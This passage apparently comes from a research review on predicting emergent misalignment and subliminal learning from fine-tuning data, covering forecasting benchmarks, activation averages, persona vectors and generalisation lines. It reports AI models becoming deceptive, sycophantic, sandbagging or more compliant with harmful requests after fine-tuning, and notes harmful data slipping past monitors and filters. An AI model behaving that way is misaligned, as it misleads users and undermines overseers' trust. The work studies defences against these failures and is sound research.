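Emergent misalignment also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. They planned two runs of each with different random seeds, and compared how the resulting models completed 240 unfinished sentences. A model counted as affected if its insecure version was significantly more misaligned than its secure version. They then repeated the test with reckless medical advice.

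| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | 2 of 12 consistently, 3 more in one run only | 12 of 12 |
| Avoidable by stopping early, with at least 90% of the skill learned | 5 of 7 affected runs | None |

Insecure code consistently affected only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both among the largest. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the effect correlated with model size (0.67), but the researchers acknowledge that a couple of very large models could account for most of that correlation.

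Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies of each model saved during training. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and showed no statistically significant misalignment, but by the end it was the most misaligned of the open models. They had to test for misalignment throughout training to find where to stop, so early stopping does not help a developer who has only the data. A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't prove that a model is safe.

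OpenAI does not give customers access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so the experiment on that model used a learning rate of 3% of the default. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the coding skill.

With medical advice, misalignment appeared, on average, after the model had learned only 39% of the task. The two researchers attribute this to the close connection between reckless medical advice and test questions about safety and harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with risky financial advice in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. The better a model fitted the training data, the more misaligned it usually became. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried produced a model that had learned the data equally well and was clearly better aligned. Early stopping may therefore work mainly when the flaw in the data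 is not closely related to the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

No training method protects against both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues note that in earlier work, penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point kept emergent misalignment narrow. In their own experiments, such penalties strengthened subliminal learning, as did adding more lists.

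### Where the misbehaviour spreads

Askin and colleagues also studied which situations emergent misalignment spreads to. They built 12 fine-tuning sets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers from each set and tested it on all 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. Advice and tutoring were exceptions, since training on either strongly affected the other, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do.

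They confirmed the pattern with a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, which let them control how similar the topics and tasks were. In that model, misbehaviour also spread further from tasks it had learned well than from tasks that were difficult for it.

Suppose the internet provider's support assistant is trained on conversations that contain bad advice about choosing a broadband plan. If the pattern holds, the provider should worry more about the assistant's advice on router security than about its summaries of broadband plans. Someone relying on an embedding that groups conversations by topic would expect the opposite.

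Individual prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful but coherent answer. An open question about a risky investment leaves a lot, while a request to summarize a passage of mathematics leaves very little. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate each prompt on this, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment. The ratings require only the prompts, so a developer could use them before training to decide what to test.

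Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how its alignment scores after fine-tuning would differ between questions, with an R-squared between 0.2 and 0.5 on held-out questions. They fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer could use the method to estimate scores on untested questions, but not to anticipate problems before fine-tuning.

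### Adding the data's average to an untrained model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to make such a prediction without training the model at all. Their method treats the dataset as a whole:

1. Run every training example through the untrained model and record the activations at the last token, in each layer.
2. Average these activations over all the examples, which gives one list of numbers, h, per layer.
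3. Ask the untrained model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and replace its activations a in each layer with a + αh, where α is a scaling factor.
4. Count how often the answers name the animal, person or place of interest. This share is the forecast.

The idea is that any preference hidden in the data leaves a faint trace in the average, which α amplifies. The method resembles the use of persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. *Concept Influence* reports that researchers have used persona vectors to identify fine-tuning data that will bring out a given persona. Unlike persona vectors, the average doesn't require anyone to choose a trait first, because it comes from the data alone, but someone still has to choose the test questions.

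The researchers tested four sets of examples from teachers with a hidden preference. The panda set consisted of number lists. The sets for New York, Ronald Reagan and the UK consisted of short answers to ordinary requests, with any mention of the target filtered out. A keyword search found nothing in any of them, and neither did GPT-4o, even though its instructions explained subliminal learning. However, Feng and colleagues report that later studies found subtle traces in this kind of filtered text that people and language models can often spot.

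The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target. The last column gives the results of training on comparison data from a teacher without the preference. The researchers counted small changes in that column as no change.

| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast | After comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 0.8% |
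| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | 9.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 5.4% |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of a very large change, and the one for New York had the wrong direction. On average, the forecasts were off by 40.5 percentage points, barely better than the 46.0 from predicting no change. The method's R-squared for the rates after training is about −1.2, while guessing the average would score 0.

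Getting three of the four directions right is also less impressive than it sounds. The teachers' instructions were meant to strengthen each preference, so always predicting an increase would have worked equally well.

The choice of α makes the results harder to interpret. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast. According to their appendix, they looked for the value that brought out the preference most strongly while the model still wrote coherently. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so a forecast chosen this way can hardly fall below the starting rate, and the method had almost no chance of predicting the drop for New York. They also counted forecasts close to the starting rate as failures to detect anything, using a cut-off that varied between models and tasks. A developer with a new dataset would have to choose α and the cut-off without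 knowing the answer.

The comparison data may explain why the method was wrong about New York. Training on ordinary short answers reduced the preference for New York to 0.8%, slightly lower than training on the biased data did, so the drop probably had little to do with the hidden preference. The method seems to have detected the bias but missed a much larger effect of fine-tuning in general.

The method also greatly underestimated how often the model would name Reagan, which was actually 98.4% of the time. With α at 1 or 2, the model named him about 15% to 21% of the time. Subtracting the average instead of adding it made the model name him less often than before, so the average did contain relevant information. But at α = 3 the text began to break down into repetition and nonsense, so the method could not have come close to the actual rate. The forecast for pandas in a larger Qwen model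 was also far too low, at 23.2% against an actual rate of 63.4%.

The researchers then applied the method to safety. Before training, 40.75% of Qwen3-14B's answers to prompts designed to trick it were unsafe.

| Training data | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions about safety topics | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
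| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

All four forecasts correctly predicted an increase. The method also identified the riskier set in each pair, including the surprising case where secure code did more harm than insecure code. But it rated both sets of instructions as riskier than both sets of code, although the code did more harm. A developer who used the forecasts to choose the safest of the four sets would have picked the insecure code, which was the second most harmful.

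A forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning. Four examples were enough to predict an increase for Reagan. However, eight datasets on one model are far too few to measure a forecaster's accuracy.

The small number of examples was enough partly because they all came from the biased teacher. Wang, Xu and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder, and they leave forecasts for individual examples to future work. If only 1% of a dataset carried the preference, averaging would shrink its contribution to a hundredth. An average also gives a few unusual examples almost no weight. But Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that outliers in harmless data can weaken a model's safety disproportionately.

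## Forecasting misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench, a much larger test of forecasts than the eight datasets Wang, Xu and colleagues used. It contains over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each question is whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make one kind of misbehaviour more common.

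### What the benchmark counts as a failure

Each dataset has about 1,000 examples. Ten teach a single kind of misbehaviour in a single field, such as flattery in business advice or deliberately weak help with coding. Language models wrote these examples, and the researchers kept only those that a GPT-5 monitor did not flag as unsafe. Six more contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from two real collections, UltraChat and the supervised part of Dolci, and in most of them 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples are bad.

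The researchers measured each kind of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one question about sycophancy, a user plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four possible replies praises the plan. A model answers every question 20 times, and its score is the share of answers in which it picks the bad reply.

Harmless fine-tuning also moves these scores a little, so a rise counts as a failure only if it is statistically significant and exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average change after harmless fine-tuning plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with the multiplier set for each model. For example, if training on the six harmless datasets raises a model's sycophancy score by an average of 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the model's multiplier is 2, the threshold is 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3 points.

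Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster on results from the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using datasets that were also new to the forecaster. A developer is in the same position when they have results from older models and want to know what new data will do to a better one.

### Four signals and how they combine

The forecaster uses four signals, all available before the target model is fine-tuned:

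- the base rate, which is how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier training runs
- coherence, which is how consistently and deliberately the dataset teaches this kind of misbehaviour
- breadth, which is the dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 kinds
- the target model's own score on the multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning

Two language models produce the coherence scores. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the examples, can search the rest, and writes a report of up to 200 words on any bad patterns and how common they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some raw examples and gives a score from 0 to 100 for each kind of misbehaviour. The forecaster uses the average scores from five such readings.

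According to GPT-5, 98% to 100% of the answers in the business advice dataset agreed with the user's premise instead of assessing it. Searching for outliers would be of little use here because the flattering answers are typical.

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability p:

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate + 2.40 × breadth − 0.50 × coherence − 0.19 × earlier score

Each signal is expressed in standard deviations above or below its average in the earlier runs. If all four are average, p is 12%. It rises to 48% if breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if the base rate is too.

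Breadth is the largest of the coherence scores, so the two signals are highly correlated (0.97), and the equation uses one to adjust the other. The minus sign on coherence therefore does not mean that coherent bad data are safer. Dropping either signal left the forecasts about as good as before.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that coherence matters in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned two open models on answers from a deliberately malicious character and, separately, on incorrect advice. The malicious answers caused substantial misalignment, while the incorrect advice caused almost none.

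None of the four signals measures how unusual an individual example is. Chen and colleagues did not use an outlier score as a baseline, so their results don't show how badly one would do.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers report the Brier score as well as the AUROC, which measures only ranking. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the failure happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives 0.25. In the test set, 95 of the 426 questions ended in failure, so always answering 22% would give about 0.17.

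| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with all four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Base rate and the model's earlier score | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| Base rate only | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling without that fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 |

Chen and colleagues also asked 17 frontier models for forecasts directly, showing each one 100 training examples. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. When the target models forecast their own behaviour, their AUROC was 0.448, which is worse than chance. Three frontier models improved to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they were also given the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same data, but this requires fine-tuning the weaker models first.

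The base rate alone predicted better than any of the frontier models did from reading the data. It was also the only signal essential to the forecaster, whose AUROC fell to 0.655 without it. Some kinds of misbehaviour increase after fine-tuning much more often than others, and knowing which ones helps a lot in forecasting.

However, the base rate is the same for every dataset, so it cannot help a developer choose between two of them. When the researchers compared only questions about the same kind of misbehaviour, the base rate had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The full forecaster reached 0.79, compared with 0.70 without the two signals that come from reading the data. Reading the data therefore added about 0.1 to the AUROC on the question a developer is most likely to ask.

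The forecaster is much worse at predicting differences between models, because three of its four signals are identical for every target model and the fourth has little effect. It mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is for models in general. Yet in the earlier runs, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes depended on the particular combination of model and dataset, although some of that was noise.

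The test is also smaller than it looks, because its 426 questions cover only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat. When the researchers redrew the split between old and new models and datasets 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, so the result for any one new batch of data could differ considerably from 0.80.

On the resampled set, where half the cases are failures, the forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. If it were equally accurate on failures and non-failures, about 40% of the cases it flagged would be failures at the original failure rate of 22%. That is good enough for choosing which datasets to inspect, but not for rejecting a dataset without inspecting it.

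### Filtering data with the forecasts

To test whether forecasts help identify which examples to remove, Chen and colleagues gave them to a language model that screened examples one at a time. In a labelled mixture, half of the examples were harmless, a quarter were sycophantic and a quarter showed sandbagging, meaning deliberately poor work. Without the forecasts, the model caught 2% of the sandbagging examples, or 9% with more neutral instructions. With the forecasts, it caught 21%, but still missed most of them.

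They then filtered out 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations and fine-tuned several models on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added, on average, to the models' scores for 15 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
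| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering beat no filtering on all four models, though Qwen3.5-9B had no random comparison. On GPT-4.1, random removal worked better than filtering. On Qwen3.5-4B, random removal doubled the added misbehaviour, which is hard to explain unless these scores vary a lot with the exact choice of examples. If they do, the improvement from 2.05 to 0.92 could be partly luck.

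When the researchers replaced a tenth of the conversations with sycophantic business advice, there was more for the filter to remove. Filtering then cut the added misbehaviour by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron, compared with no filtering.

Multiple-choice scores may not reflect what a model does in conversation, so the researchers also ran a behavioural audit with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning their behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on the unfiltered data raised the average rating by 0.13, and fine-tuning on the filtered data raised it by 0.09, with overlapping error bars. After adjusting for correlation between results for the same kind of misbehaviour, the interval around 0.09 ran from −0.20 to +0.40. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the rating rose slightly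 more with the filtered data (0.31) than with the unfiltered data (0.26). The audit therefore gives no good evidence that filtering improved GPT-4.1's behaviour.

### Where the benchmark is narrow

Choosing between four written replies is an easier test of honesty than a real conversation. The internet provider's support assistant might pick the honest reply on a questionnaire but still falsely claim that the outage is over when a customer is about to cancel. The forecaster learned to predict questionnaire results, so its AUROC of 0.80 applies only to those. Nobody has measured how well it predicts behaviour in conversation.

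The datasets are also much smaller than a commercial model's. The tendency to credit other companies' models to Ai2 came from 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 examples. A random sample of 200 examples from that collection would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. GPT-5 could also search by keyword, but that would first require a hypothesis about the problem. In the benchmark's mixed datasets, by contrast, bad examples make up at least a tenth of the data whenever the researchers added any.

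All the training was supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't cover preference data or reinforcement learning. The forecaster also needs a list of possible failures, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the breadth score could be adapted to warn of misbehaviour nobody has listed.

### Persona vectors: scoring data by direction

Persona vectors, the trait directions that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025, offer a way to score both whole datasets and single examples. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes how to find the vector for a trait such as dishonesty. Researchers instruct a model to show the trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another, then subtract the average activations:

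v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

They score a training answer by running it through the model before fine-tuning and measuring how far the activations h extend in the direction v, which is (h · v)/|v|.

Suppose activations consist of only two numbers. Dishonest answers average (3, 1) and honest ones (1, 1), so the persona vector v is (2, 0). A training answer at (2.5, 6) scores 2.5 and another at (1, 6) scores 1. An outlier detector might flag both because of the 6, which has nothing to do with honesty. The persona vector score depends only on the first number, so the answer at (2.5, 6) ranks as more dishonest. Unlike a distance, the score also distinguishes an exceptionally honest answer from an exceptionally dishonest one.

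*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 work found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifted a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. Because measuring that shift requires a fine-tuned model, the 2025 researchers also proposed scoring the training data before fine-tuning to flag suspicious datasets.

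Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested how reliable such advance scores are. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. The data's scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose with the level of wrongness in all four subjects, so the vectors identified the more harmful datasets within a subject. But a second language model had assigned the levels of wrongness, and its ratings would have identified the same datasets.

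In their second, harder experiment, they took 12 facts from recent news and wrote two datasets for each, both teaching the same false version. For the first dataset, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the second, they told it to describe a world in which the false version was true, including the consequences. They removed these instructions before training. The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment than the second for 11 of the 12 facts.

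Persona vectors detected falsehoods in both kinds of dataset but gave them similar scores on every trait, so the scores did not predict which kind would do more harm. Filters for harmful content did worse. They flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, although they flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

The datasets did differ in whether the model still represented the true fact as true after learning to state the false one. Among models trained on the first kind of dataset, this measure had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment when one exceptional fact was left out, but it can only be taken after training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a correct update could have the same effect if it contradicts what the model learned earlier. Suppose the provider stops charging customers for leaving a contract early and trains its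 assistant to say so, but the model still represents the fee as current because it learned from old web pages. Every training answer would be true, but the assistant would be learning to state something it represents as false.

For single examples, the closest evidence comes from a related method. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a compliance vector by subtracting a model's average activations for refusals from its average activations for answers that comply with harmful requests. They used this vector to score each example in two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Training on high-scoring examples significantly weakened the safeguards of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while training on low-scoring ones largely preserved them. The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had become more likely to comply with the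 harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the risky examples tended to be open-ended questions with longer answers. The score may therefore work partly because it tracks answer length, which a developer could measure without a model.

To use either kind of vector, someone must choose the trait beforehand and have access to the model's activations. Chen and colleagues' forecaster needs only the model's answers, so it also works for closed models such as GPT-4.1.

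### A line between two domains

After fine-tuning a model, a developer can measure its misbehaviour in the training domain and use that to try to estimate its misbehaviour elsewhere. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Accuracy was usually lower on the unfamiliar ones, but by a predictable amount. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on newly collected pictures of the same ten classes, a straight line fitted the results with an R-squared above 0.99.

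The line becomes straight only after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. This converts a rate into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Raw rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a line plotted through them would have to bend at the ends.

Longer training, more data of the same kind and different model sizes moved classifiers along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on unfamiliar data, but not off it. Miller and colleagues found an exception when they trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse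 the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, replaced accuracy with the rate of misbehaviour:

Φ⁻¹(rate in new domain) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in training domain)

Here is an illustration with an intercept a of −1 and a slope b of 0.5:

| Rate in training domain | After the transform | Predicted value in new domain | Predicted rate in new domain |
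|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.5 | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 16% |
| 84% | 1 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 98% | 2 | 0 | 50% |

The last 14 points in the training domain add 19 points in the new one, more than the previous 34 points added. If the results follow this line, a developer who stopped training at 84% would avoid much of the spread to the new domain.

### How well the line predicts new models

Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to agree excessively with users (sycophancy). The training data for unsafe advice covered medicine or extreme sports, and the tests included cooking, home repairs and cybersecurity. The training data for sycophancy covered law or medicine, and the tests included finance and sport.

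Each line was tested by fitting it to four of the models and using it to predict the fifth model's results. The median R-squared was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R-squared was negative, so the line did worse than guessing the average of the fifth model's own results.

Prediction failed worst for OLMo 3. When the researchers predicted its unsafe cooking advice from its advice on extreme sports, R-squared was −6.81, although the error was only 14 points. R-squared was so low because OLMo's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied between runs. OLMo's line from extreme sports to medicine was also unusually flat, with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

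Two things make the higher R-squared for sycophancy less surprising. Sycophancy rates in new domains were often close to the rate in the training domain, so assuming they were equal might have predicted almost as well. The learning rates also ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some runs must have barely changed the model while others changed it a great deal, and such a wide range makes a high R-squared easier to get.

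A line also applies only to the judge that scored the answers. The results followed a line under both sets of criteria, but of the same 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, 25.4% were classed as unsafe under the researchers' main criteria and 4.3% as misaligned under the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment.

This method works only after fine-tuning, because it starts from the fine-tuned model's rate of misbehaviour in the training domain. It also requires earlier measurements in the new domain. To predict unsafe advice about router security from bad advice about broadband plans, the internet provider would need several fine-tuned models already tested on both. It would then already have questions about router security, and testing the new assistant on them would be more reliable than using the line.

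The lines are more useful for comparing ways of training. Mukherjee and colleagues found that common ways of restraining fine-tuning, such as limiting the size of the changes, hardly altered the slope. They reduced unsafe advice in other domains mainly by making the model learn less in the training domain. Training only the last three layers did change the slope. It was 0.37 from medicine to home repairs, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained.

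They checked this by pairing runs that had almost the same rate of unsafe advice in the training domain. Across all pairs, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate in new domains by a median of 2 points. Among pairs where at least half of the answers in the training domain were unsafe, the median reduction was 28 points. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.
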